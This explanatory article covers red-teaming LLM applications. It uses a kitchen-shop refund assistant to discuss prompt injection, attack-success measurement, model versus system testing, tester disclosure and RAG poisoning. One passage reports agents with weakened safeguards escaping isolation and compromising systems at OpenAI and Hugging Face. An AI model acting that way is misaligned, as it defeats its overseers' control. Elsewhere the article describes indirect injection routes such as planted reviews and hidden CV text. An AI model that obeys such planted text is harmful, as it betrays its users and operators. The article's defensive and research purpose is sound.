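# Red-teaming LLM applications with knowledge of how they are built

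## What surrounds the model in an LLM application

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes text in and returns text. An LLM application is a product that a developer builds on one or more such models: a customer-service chat, a coding assistant, a search engine that writes out its answers. The developer surrounds the model with instructions, documents, links to other software and safety checks. The arrangement of those parts, and of the data flowing between them, is the application's architecture. (Machine-learning researchers also use "architecture" for the internal layout of the neural network, which is a different matter.)

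Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails before somebody hostile does. In architecture-aware red-teaming, testers use their knowledge of how an application fits together to choose and tailor their attacks.

The term "red team" comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". Cybersecurity adopted it for exercises where skilled intruders try to break into a particular network. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and found that the term is used much less precisely in AI. To many people, an AI red team is a group that repeatedly prompts a model to try to get output its developer has ruled out. Workshop participants generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, though some red-teamers dispute this. Participants also acknowledged that no best practices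 exist yet.

A red-teaming exercise can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, so CSET advises treating the results as a snapshot under particular conditions, never as an assurance of safety. Most exercises also test the model in isolation. If an application exchanges data with a search engine or a weather service, attacks on the model alone will miss failures that arise in the exchange.

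### Model, product and system

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, written at the data and evaluation company Scale AI, separate three things that a tester might attack:

- A model is a neural network that its developer has trained to perform some behaviour.
- A product is an application that people reach through a screen or a programming interface and that serves some use. "Application" and "product" are interchangeable in this sense.
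- A system is the product in its surroundings, including the monitoring, the engineering staff, the users and whatever else in the outside world affects it.

A product is sometimes almost the same as its model, as when customers send requests directly to a video model. But a financial-analysis agent built on a reasoning model differs greatly from the model inside it. The paper's main argument, that red teams should prioritize the safety of the whole system over the robustness of the model, depends on this distinction.

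Two products can also use the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos have the same underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Safeguards can also change which model answers a question. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer questions on some topics. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. Anyone who asked Fable 5 a question that triggered them was therefore testing a check, a rerouting rule and a second model.

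### The parts

The parts below are common in LLM applications, though few applications have all of them. The descriptions of the system prompt, retrieval and agents follow the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency.

- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the developer places ahead of the other text the model reads. It can affect safety a good deal. When Anthropic tested its Mythos 5.1 model on claude.ai in 2026, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests.
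- The retrieval layer searches documents or the web for passages that bear on the user's question and adds them to the model's input.
- A tool is software that the model can ask for, such as an email sender or a database search. The model only writes the request, the tool call; ordinary code carries it out. A tool description tells the model what the tool does and when to use it.
- A router picks the model or agent that will handle a request.
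- A filter is a separate check, often another model, that blocks or flags inputs or outputs.
- Memory holds notes from one conversation for use in later ones.
- An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it has finished a task. Some applications have several agents that send each other messages.

Researchers have studied these parts unevenly. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, selected from 743 records. About 66% of the papers dealt with what a model takes in, such as prompt injections and jailbreaks, and 4.7% with what an agent does, such as misusing tools or escaping the closed environment it runs in. The gap probably overstates how neglected agent actions are, because the review sorted papers by primary vulnerability,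 and an injection that ends in a harmful tool call could reasonably go in either group.

### One request through a shop assistant

An online shop for kitchen goods might have a chat assistant with every part on the list. A customer writes that a kettle bought last month leaks and asks for a refund.

1. The input filter, a small model, reads the customer's message and a short policy that the shop's developers wrote. It returns "allow" or "block", and the application's code acts on the answer. This message passes.

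2. The router reads the same message together with the developers' one-line descriptions of two agents, one for product advice and one for returns. It returns a name, and the code forwards the message to the returns agent.

3. The code now starts to assemble the input for that agent's model. It takes the system prompt from the developers. It adds the tool descriptions, most of them the shop's own work, though a courier company wrote the one for booking a collection. It adds a memory note from an earlier chat. A model wrote that note, but out of things the customer had told it, so the customer is partly its author. The customer's new message goes in too.

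4. The retrieval layer searches the shop's pages and adds the returns policy, the manufacturer's care instructions and two reviews that mention leaks. Staff wrote the policy. Anybody with an account could have written the reviews. The model then reads everything from steps 3 and 4 as a single stretch of text, and returns a tool call asking for the order record.

5. Ordinary code checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, fetches the record and appends it to the input. The price and date come from the shop's own systems. A driver typed the delivery note, and whoever placed the order typed the gift message. The model reads the whole input again, now longer.

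6. The returns agent has no permission to pay out money, so its model writes a message asking the payments agent for a refund of £35. The payments agent's model reads its own system prompt, its tool descriptions and that message. Another model wrote the message, under the influence of everything it had read in the previous steps. The payments model returns a call to the refund tool. Code carries out the call because the sum is under £50, and would have sent a larger one to a member of staff.

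7. The returns agent's model reads the confirmation and drafts a reply. The output filter reads the draft and lets it through. The code shows it to the customer and saves a new memory note, which will enter some later conversation at step 3.

The customer sees one question and one answer. In between, several models process text from developers, staff, a manufacturer, a courier company, its driver, reviewers and other models, and the exchange moves money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes red-teaming a model, which looks for harmful text, from red-teaming an agent, which looks for harmful actions. A test that checks only text would miss an agent that answers politely while a tool call leaks private data.

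Such an action may also need several steps, each of which looks harmless on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends judging an agent's whole sequence of actions. It lists attacks by where text enters: the user's turn (step 1 in the shop), tool output (step 5), memory (step 3) and messages from other agents (step 6).

### Instructions, data and prompt injection

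At step 4 the model's input contains the developers' instructions, the customer's request and a stranger's review of a kettle. A person at a returns desk would know whose wishes count, but the model receives all three as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text, and predicts the next token. The application's developers can put labels around the review, but the labels are also text in that sequence. The model's developer can train it to give more weight to the system prompt, which makes the model more likely to follow the developers' instructions but doesn't guarantee it.

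*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares this with the old telephone network, where control signals travelled on the same line as the voice, so a caller could whistle commands to the exchange. In the 1980s a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. NIST points to the same missing separation in LLM applications, and both sources liken it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone enters a database command where a website expects ordinary data, and the database runs it.

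In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. A program can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data, whatever it contains. An LLM has no internal distinction between commands and data, so this fix isn't available and prompt injection may never be eliminated in the same way. David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He recommends using ordinary code to limit what the application can do. The £50 limit at step 6 is an example, since it holds no matter what the payments model has read.

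This leaves room for models to get much better at resisting attacks, and they have. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and that it had trained a red-teaming model to find harder attacks. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, agreed that such training seems effective. He would still not deploy an application in which one injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts do not show that a more sophisticated attacker would also fail.

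The two forms of prompt injection differ in who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the application's user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. (A jailbreak is a related attack in which the user tries to get output that the model's restrictions forbid.) In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into content that the application will read later, and may never open the chat. David C gives the example of a job applicant who uses hidden text in a CV to instruct a recruiter's screening model to approve it. In the shop, a review or a delivery note could carry such instructions.

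According to NIST, a direct injection attacker needs to be able to send queries, while an indirect one needs control over some document or web page. The victim can also differ. A customer who injects instructions directly is working against the shop from within their own account. Instructions in a review take effect in the session of any customer whose question retrieves it, where that customer's orders and permissions are accessible. Agent hijacking, in which injected content makes an agent carry out the attacker's task, is the subject of *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

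### Attack success rate

Testers usually report results as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

If 10 of 200 attempts reach the attacker's goal, the rate is 5%. This rate depends heavily on how the testers work. Wang and colleagues point out that a red team that tries one successful jailbreak and stops will report a 100% failure rate for the model. If the team also tries 99 jailbreaks that fail, it will report 1%, even though the model is equally vulnerable in both cases.

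Repetition matters even more. Models choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in K tries is then

1 − (1 − p)^K

Even a p of 5% is too high if an attacker can leave a hundred reviews. With ten reviews, the attack succeeds at least once 40% of the time, and with a hundred, 99.4% of the time.

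The formula overestimates attack success when some goals are easier to achieve than others. Suppose an attack on one goal works half the time and attacks on nine others never work. The average for a single try is 5% again, but after a hundred tries it has risen only to 10%. Measured rates tend to fall between this case and the formula's prediction. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, and found success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Uniform odds of 4.7% would have given 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. CAISI tried five hijacking tasks on an agent running a 2024 Claude model, and the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25, where uniform odds would have given practically 100%. Some of these tasks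 succeeded far more often than others, which supports the explanation that differences between goals slow the rise.

Two success rates are therefore comparable only if the testers counted in the same way, and often they did not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that had reported a success rate of 89% for one jailbreaking method and 31% for another. The first method got 392 responses per harmful request, and one success among them was enough, while the second got only one response. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time. The researchers also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the older Llama 2 7B Chat model, 50 times each at a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks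 in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on Llama 2, though with a different judge.

The judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, is another source of error. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two applications. The first application's judge recognises 90% of the real successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. The second application's judge recognises 76% of the successes and miscounts 16% of the failures, so the measured rate is 46%. The second application looks clearly safer, even though the two are equally vulnerable and both judges are right 80% of the time.

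Developers' published figures differ in the same ways. For prompt injection, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave rates for Opus 4.8 at several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection test for Gemini 3.x. Rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat had earlier reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

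### Two kinds of inside knowledge

Security testers call a test black-box when they have no inside access, white-box when they have full access, and grey-box when they have something in between. These terms are ambiguous for an LLM application, because a tester could have inside access to the model, the application around it, or both.

One is the inside of the model, including its weights, which are the numbers set by training. A tester who has the weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output, and can use an algorithm to search for inputs that break the model's restrictions. NIST's definition of a white-box attack mostly concerns this kind of knowledge, namely the training data, the network's layout and its settings, but it also covers attackers who know which protections the model or the system has. Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming*, a guide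 from a maker of testing software, considers only the model and advises most developers to do black-box testing because they have no access to the weights.

The other kind of inside knowledge is knowledge of the application's design, which includes its parts and prompts, the permissions of each tool, and the paths along which data travels. A tester can know all of this without access to the model's weights, as the shop's developers do when they rent their model from another company. The company that trained the model has the weights and can run white-box tests on it, but may not know the shop's refund limit or anything else about the applications that use the model. This split is common because, as NIST notes, different organisations often do the training, the deployment and the application building. A test can therefore be "black-box" in Promptfoo's sense even when the tester knows the application's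 whole design.

For the shop assistant, three sorts of test would start from the following knowledge.

| | Model-only test | Blind test of the application | Architecture-aware test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester attacks | The model behind the returns agent, with nothing around it | The live chat, as a customer would | The whole assistant, usually in a test copy |
| The model | Name and version; perhaps the weights | Unknown, unless the shop advertises it | Name and version of each model; weights not needed |
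| System prompts | None of the shop's | Unknown | Full text for each agent |
| Retrieval | Absent | Unknown, though replies may resemble the help pages | Every source, and who can write to it |
| Tools | Absent, or stand-ins of the tester's own | Only what the replies reveal | Descriptions, permissions and the £50 limit |
| Router and filters | Absent | Unknown; a blocked message looks much like a refusal | Position of each, and what it reads |
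| Memory and other agents | Absent | Unknown | What the assistant saves, and which agent accepts requests from which |
| What the tester can observe | The model's text | The final reply, and any refund that arrives | Replies, tool calls and messages between agents |

Real tests do not always fit one column, because some cover more than the bare model but less than the product a customer gets. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent, in coding and computer-use settings, without the additional safeguards the company applies in production.

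The information in the architecture-aware column also changes where a tester looks first. A blind tester of the shop would most likely spend the day typing into the chat. A tester who knows the design would see that strangers' reviews reach the returns agent and that the payments agent acts on the returns agent's output, and would check early on whether the wording of a review can affect a refund.

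## The main views on what to test and what to tell the testers

Anyone who commissions a red-teaming exercise has to decide whether the testers will attack the model by itself or the application that people use, and how much to tell the testers about how the target works. Researchers, AI companies and security specialists disagree about both decisions.

Safety engineers in older fields would find it easy to choose what to test, because they assess a system for the conditions in which it will be used. For a self-driving car, these include the roads, speed limits and weather. Work on LLM safety usually covers dangers that don't depend on any particular use, such as a model's ability to evade human control or to explain how to make a bomb. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the first approach "downstream" safety and the second "upstream" safety.

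### The case for testing the model

AI companies spend heavily on red-teaming their models before release. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) write that this practice assumes safety is a property of the model, an assumption so common that people rarely state it. They think it is wrong. There are still good reasons to test models.

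The model behind the shop's returns agent may also answer questions for a bank, a school and thousands of other organisations. If the company that trained it finds a weakness and removes it, all those products benefit, including those whose developers have no red team. A single team testing the products one by one, at two weeks each, would need about 190 years to get through 5,000 of them. Wang and colleagues, who want red teams to concentrate on products, accept that a flaw found in one product can make many others vulnerable if it depends on something general, such as a jailbreak that works almost everywhere. Models from different companies can also share a weakness. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) recall in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models that had it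 too.

Model tests also make comparison easier. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes an automated set-up in which an attacking model writes the requests, the target model answers them, and a third model judges the answers. A tester can swap in a different target and leave everything else the same. Applications are harder to compare. An attack that tries to get a refund from the shop has no counterpart in a maths tutor, and the two products shouldn't have the same rules. Wang and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool for novelists might reasonably allow material that a children's tutor should refuse.

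Some safeguards work best in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the examples of sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text, which are objectionable however they are used, so a model can refuse such requests without any context. Intimate images of adults are less clear-cut, because the model has no way to check whether the person shown has agreed. Many developers refuse them all, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile trade-off. Refusing to write any emails, in case some are fraudulent, would harm legitimate users far more.

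A developer can also try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, describes trying this by restricting the training data or by altering the model's weights or internal representations. The shop can do neither with a model it rents. *Position* still recommends adding filters, because each kind of control fails in characteristic ways when a developer relies on it alone.

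Other failures come from the model's own aims. *AI Safety* (2026) separates faults in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight around it. If a model tended to deceive its users, every application built on it would start with that problem, so it would make sense to look for the tendency before building any of them.

Sinha and colleagues note that a developer can't repair a model's vulnerabilities after publishing its weights, so testing has to come first. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and according to Wang and colleagues a few rounds are generally enough to break its safeguards. The developer therefore learns little about the eventual risk from checking whether the model refuses harmful requests, and would learn more from testing what the model can do once the refusals are gone.

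### What the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on model tests, using the example of phishing, in which a fraudulent email gets someone to open a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, LLMs wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to particular people. But such an email may contain only a reminder that a project deadline is close and a link to the details. The harmful part is the linked web page, which the model never processes, so the only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing any emails.

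The same difficulty arises when a student asks for help with an essay question, since nothing in the question shows that it is homework. It also arises with propaganda, because somebody could ask a model for accurate summaries of true news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Users can explain what they want the text for, but those with bad intentions can lie. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can settle a safety question by looking at the model alone, and that defences against misuse belong mainly outside it.

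Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied two months later in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (O'Keefe, 2024). He thinks the essay makes a number of important points and some incorrect ones, and he objects to its general rule. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting where people use it. In his view, finding the best place takes skill and careful thought, and blanket statements that exclude either don't help.

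The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, and they say outright that red-teaming a model is not useless. They still presume that a defence against misuse should go outside the model, while O'Keefe would decide case by case. The two sides also mean different things by a "model property". O'Keefe is asking where to put a safeguard, while Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with where one can find out whether a use is safe. A safeguard may belong inside the model and still need testing inside the application, just as a car's brakes are fitted in the factory but whether it stops in time also depends on its load and the road.

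The essay gives only limited support to application testing, however. If the shop had a tool for writing marketing emails, testing the whole tool would have the same problem as testing its model, because the fraudulent web page would be outside both. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defending against phishing with email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which protect the recipient. Since people can always misuse a model, they want red teams to measure instead what new abilities it gives attackers, such as automating a whole cyberattack from research to theft, so that defenders get early warning. They argue that outsiders should lead this work because a developer has little incentive to discover a dangerous ability that it can't remove.

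All of this mainly concerns misuse by the user. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to prompt injection, where the case for testing the application is more direct.

### The application as the attack surface

Wang and colleagues argue that a safe model can become dangerous when a developer connects it to a payment service, a code interpreter or even another safe model. Scale AI, summarizing their paper, compares this to mixing household cleaners that are harmless on their own. Wang and colleagues therefore want red teams to attack the whole product, including its interface, retrieval and plug-ins. They cite surveys of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which focused on the model and ignored how people would use it.

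Whether an action is harmful can depend on facts that aren't in the request. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that clicks a button to save a password in the browser, which is fine on a personal computer but not on a public one. A tester has to know what kind of computer the agent is using to judge the click.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) draws on the principle, from the accident researcher and engineer Nancy Leveson, that safety arises from a whole system, never from a single component, so people have to control it at the system level. In the shop, it is reasonable to let the assistant pay small refunds without asking staff, or to let it read reviews, but risky to let it do both. Some failures like this take time to appear. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns about systems that seem competent while they store unsafe information for later, as the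 shop's assistant might do if it saved a misleading memory note.

In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and elsewhere go further. They want developers to treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a downloaded program, and to enforce the important rules in the software around it. Their main reason is that researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models resist attack by improving the models, and attackers kept getting through. The paper also expresses the same doubt as David C that models will ever reliably separate instructions from data.

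If that is right, a good result in a model test is not enough reason to give the model more permissions. The same view suggests a test in which the shop's red team assumes that an injection has already succeeded, replaces the payments agent's model with a stand-in that requests improper refunds, and checks which refunds the code allows.

The same paper mentions a real case in which both layers mattered. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, agents with reduced model-level safeguards got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Either stronger isolation or full model-level safeguards might have stopped them.

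*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges a weakness in enforcing rules in code. A phone app does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent gets a new task in ordinary language each time, and nobody yet has a reliable way to turn such a task into exact rules. Writing a £50 limit is easy, but writing a rule that decides whether this customer deserves a refund for this kettle is much harder. The shop relies on the model's judgement for that decision, so that judgement is worth testing.

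An application's operator also has defences that a model lacks. It can watch how a user behaves over many conversations, ban the account, or patch a weakness soon after someone finds it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that judging an account after hundreds of queries is much easier than judging each query as it arrives. Wang and colleagues add that where harm builds up slowly, how quickly the operator notices may matter more than any single bad answer. A test of the model alone would miss this defence. Wang and colleagues want red teams to attack the monitoring as well, by trying to finish a forbidden task without triggering it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues that operators need continuous monitoring even after a good red-teaming exercise, because tests inevitably lag behind attacks that are new or specific to one deployment.

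Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want to widen the target further. They argue that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking, and that AI companies have narrowed it to finding flaws in models they have already built. They want red teams to follow a system through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. Before the shop built anything, a red team would ask whether it needed AI for refunds at all. At the design stage, the team would look for ways to corrupt the data passing between the parts. Majumdar and colleagues would still test the model, because knowledge of the system helps testers decide what to try on the model, and flaws in the model can change the risk assessment of the system.

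The main drawback of application testing is the work involved. Wang and colleagues admit that a realistic test of an agent takes a lot of engineering, including imitation websites, virtual machines and simulated network traffic. The result applies to one product and may be out of date as soon as someone changes a tool or the model.

### Lessons from conventional cybersecurity

Red-teaming is decades old in conventional cybersecurity, and Sinha and colleagues think AI red-teaming should become a branch of that work. They base this on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on conventional red-teaming. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, and none of the conventional ones did. But the AI papers reported no planning stage with the client, no scanning of the target and no attacks on ordinary software. Real attackers go for whatever is weakest, which in the shop might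 be the model or an old flaw in the order database.

Some people object that AI is so different from other software that conventional security methods would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. They would prefer separate centres for reporting AI vulnerabilities and separate reward schemes for finding them. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers will combine AI vulnerabilities with conventional ones anyway. Majumdar and colleagues also want to borrow from cybersecurity, but they admit that its methods may not transfer fully to systems that behave probabilistically. With conventional software, by contrast, a tester can usually repeat a successful break-in.

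A programmer can often fix an ordinary software vulnerability with a small change to the code, but many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Conventional security has a few problems of this kind, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. According to Sinha and colleagues, the industry responds to them by patching known attacks, making others harder to carry out, and adding further layers of defence. A red team that finds a weakness in a model with no known fix can still recommend changes to the rest of the application, but only if it has examined those parts too.

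In conventional red-teaming, the host organisation and the testers also agree on rules of engagement in advance. These set out the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate, the limits on what testers may do, and how they will report their findings. How much the testers should know depends on the purpose of the test. If a company wants to see whether its staff would notice an intruder, the testers should start with roughly what an intruder would have. If it wants to find as many weaknesses as possible in two weeks, there is less reason to withhold information from them.

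### The case for telling testers the design

Attackers have more time than testers. Suppose a tester with no inside knowledge has a 1% chance per day of finding a particular weakness in an application. A five-day test will miss it 95% of the time. If attackers together spend 500 days on the application, the chance that at least one finds it is above 99%.

A blind test that finds nothing should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of whether the weakness exists. Someone who started at 50% should now be at 49%. If knowing the design raised the tester's daily chance of finding the weakness to 30%, five days without a finding would lower the estimate to 14%. These numbers are invented, and the size of the benefit depends on how much knowing the design helps, but they show why a clean result from well-informed testers can be stronger evidence.

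Security specialists have a much older argument for assuming that the attacker knows the design. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a writer on military ciphers, held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. An army that loses a key can change it quickly, but it can't easily replace an encryption method its officers already use.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, apply this principle to defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They assume an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power, because they want to find out whether the defence works, not just how much effort it takes to break. They complain that most developers of such defences test them with a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program that nobody has adapted to the defence. Blocking one fixed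 attack is usually easy, so passing such a test proves little. Their own adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences they tried. The attackers' large computing budgets and persistence also contributed, so the result doesn't show how much knowing the design helped.

Knowledge of the design also helps testers work out which safeguard is stopping harmful requests. Wang and colleagues recommend testing each safeguard on its own as well as in the full system, because a strong one may hide another's weakness. Suppose the shop's model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and its filter misses 10%. If the two failures are unrelated, only 1% of requests get past both. If the model and the filter fail on the same requests, 10% get through and the filter adds nothing. A tester who sees only the final replies can measure the combined rate but can't tell how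 much each safeguard contributes. The filter might be stopping nearly everything, and a small change to it could then expose a weak model.

Finally, some useful red-teaming is impossible unless testers can see the design. For example, Majumdar and colleagues propose early reviews, when testers have only a plan to attack.

Kerckhoffs's principle describes what a good defence should withstand, though, and doesn't require anyone to publish anything. It also applies less well to LLM applications, because many of their safeguards have no equivalent of a cipher's secret key. If an attacker learns exactly which requests a filter misses, the developer can't restore the protection by changing a password. A developer who fears disclosure for this reason is admitting that the defence depends partly on secrecy, which is a weakness but may also be a good reason to keep the secret until there is a better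 defence.

### The case for telling them only what the test needs

A thief could learn from a full description of the shop's assistant which texts strangers can write, which agent can pay out money, and the amount below which staff don't check payments. Every tester with a copy could lose it, sell it or have it stolen. Competitors could also use the prompts, routing rules and choice of model for each task, which may have taken the developer months to get right.

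Large AI companies have said little publicly about some of their safeguards, even whether they exist. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that Google DeepMind's report on its safeguards contained almost no information about them and didn't mention that the company used classifiers to block harmful output. xAI said it had deployed "filters" against misuse for biological and chemical weapons but didn't explain what they were or how well they worked. A developer can tell a small group of testers much more in confidence than it tells the public, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with American and British government institutes in 2025.

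Another argument for restraint is realism. A red team is supposed to imitate an attacker, and most attackers start without the design. Wang and colleagues want researchers to be explicit about what their imagined attackers know and can do. Members of the public usually can't see inside a model, and they can't send it unlimited queries because the operator may ban them or fix the weakness. Majumdar and colleagues add that real attacks are often less sophisticated than the ones in academic papers. Neither group argues for withholding designs from testers, but if a test should resemble a real attack, it is reasonable to ask why testers should get a design that most attackers don't have.

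Privileged knowledge can make everyday risk look greater than it is. Suppose informed testers find an attack on the shop that works 60% of the time, but only one attacker in a thousand would discover it without knowing the design. Any one attacker without that knowledge then has a 0.06% chance of success. A shop that considered only the 60% might spend its budget on this weakness and neglect a cruder one that hundreds of customers will find. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend that red teams weigh both the harm from each vulnerability and the likelihood that someone will exploit it.

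However, the low figure holds only while attackers work alone. Among a thousand independent attackers, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds the weakness, and that person can tell the others. An employee or former contractor may also know the design already, and Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI experts fail to consider such insiders. A developer might accept the remaining risk for an application that handles small refunds, but it would be harder to accept for one that controls bank transfers.

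A diagram given to testers may also be wrong, because developers forget about old tools and test accounts. A team that works through the parts on the diagram may never look for one that is missing from it, while a blind tester who tries everything might find it by luck. An informed team can check the diagram against the running application, but that takes some of the time the diagram was meant to save.

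### Two separate decisions

What to test and how much to tell the testers are separate choices, and published work combines them in different ways. Wang and colleagues favour testing whole products against realistic attackers, who often know little about how the product works inside. Nasr and colleagues assume attackers who know a great deal, but they test each defence on its own rather than as part of a finished product. The shop could commission one or more of the four tests below.

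| | Testers know little | Testers know a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | They send requests to the returns agent's model through ordinary paid access. The shop learns how the model compares with others it could rent. | They have the weights and details of the training. The model's developer learns what a determined attacker could get out of it, which matters most if the weights are public or a thief might take them. |
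| Whole application | They use the live chat as customers. The shop learns what an outsider can achieve in the time allowed. | They have the prompts, permissions and data flows. The shop learns whether a stranger's review can lead to a refund, and which safeguard should have stopped it. |

In practice both choices are matters of degree. *AI Safety* notes that a complete system, once tested and surrounded with checks, can become a component of a larger one. The shop's assistant might one day take requests from customers' own shopping agents, and testing the assistant alone would then cover only part of the system, as testing the model alone does now. A developer might also tell testers only part of what it knows, such as what each tool can do but not the exact wording of its filter's instructions.

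A developer can also tell the testers more partway through a test. If they spend a few days attacking the shop blind and then receive the design, their early findings give a rough idea of what outsiders could do, and the later ones show what the blind attempt missed. The blind phase has to come first, because testers can't forget the design once they have seen it. Some of the later findings may come from the extra days rather than the design, so a careful developer would also have a second team test blind for the same total time.

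### The facts that would settle the disagreement

Much of the dispute comes down to facts that researchers can check:

- What failures does each part of an application add? If retrieval, tools and routing rarely cause harm that a model test would have missed, most developers can save themselves the cost of testing the whole product. If they often do, a good result for the model is a poor basis for launching an application.
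- Do a model's results carry over? Even if the rates change inside an application, the ranking of models might stay the same. The shop could then use published comparisons to choose a model, though not to estimate its own risk.
- How much does knowing the design help? A large benefit strengthens the case for informing testers, but it also means that a leak would do more damage.
- Can outsiders work out the design anyway? If a customer can extract the system prompt in an afternoon, keeping it from testers handicaps only the testers. If patient attackers learn little, secrecy offers some real protection.
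- What does disclosure cost in practice? Leaks and lost trade secrets are plausible harms, but their likelihood depends on how many people see the design, how much of it they see, and what protections the developer and the testers agree on.

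## Attacks that arrive through retrieved documents and web search

Researchers can find out which failures one part of an application adds by switching that part on and off while keeping the model the same. The retrieval layer is well suited to this experiment.

### How a passage reaches the model

Engineers call a model with a retrieval layer retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages and indexes them. In many systems a small neural network, the encoder, turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. When a question Q arrives, an encoder does the same to the question, and the retriever scores every passage T:

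score(Q, T) = similarity(embedding of Q, embedding of T)

A simple way to compute the similarity is to multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. The passages with the highest scores, often five or ten, go into the model's input with the question. Some systems match words instead of embeddings. Many also have a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each top-scoring passage and keeps the best few.

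The score depends on how well a passage fits the question, not on who wrote the passage or whether it is true, so a stranger's review of a kettle is scored the same way as the shop's returns policy.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions that an attack by this route has to meet. The retriever must select the planted text for the question the attacker cares about, and the text must then make the model say or do what the attacker wants. For one planted text, the chance of success is therefore

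P(success) = P(the retriever selects it) × P(it changes the outcome, once the model reads it)

Suppose a planted review is retrieved in 20% of chats about leaking kettles and changes the model's behaviour in 5% of those chats. The attack then works in 1% of all chats about leaking kettles, and the shop could lower that figure by improving either the retriever or the model.

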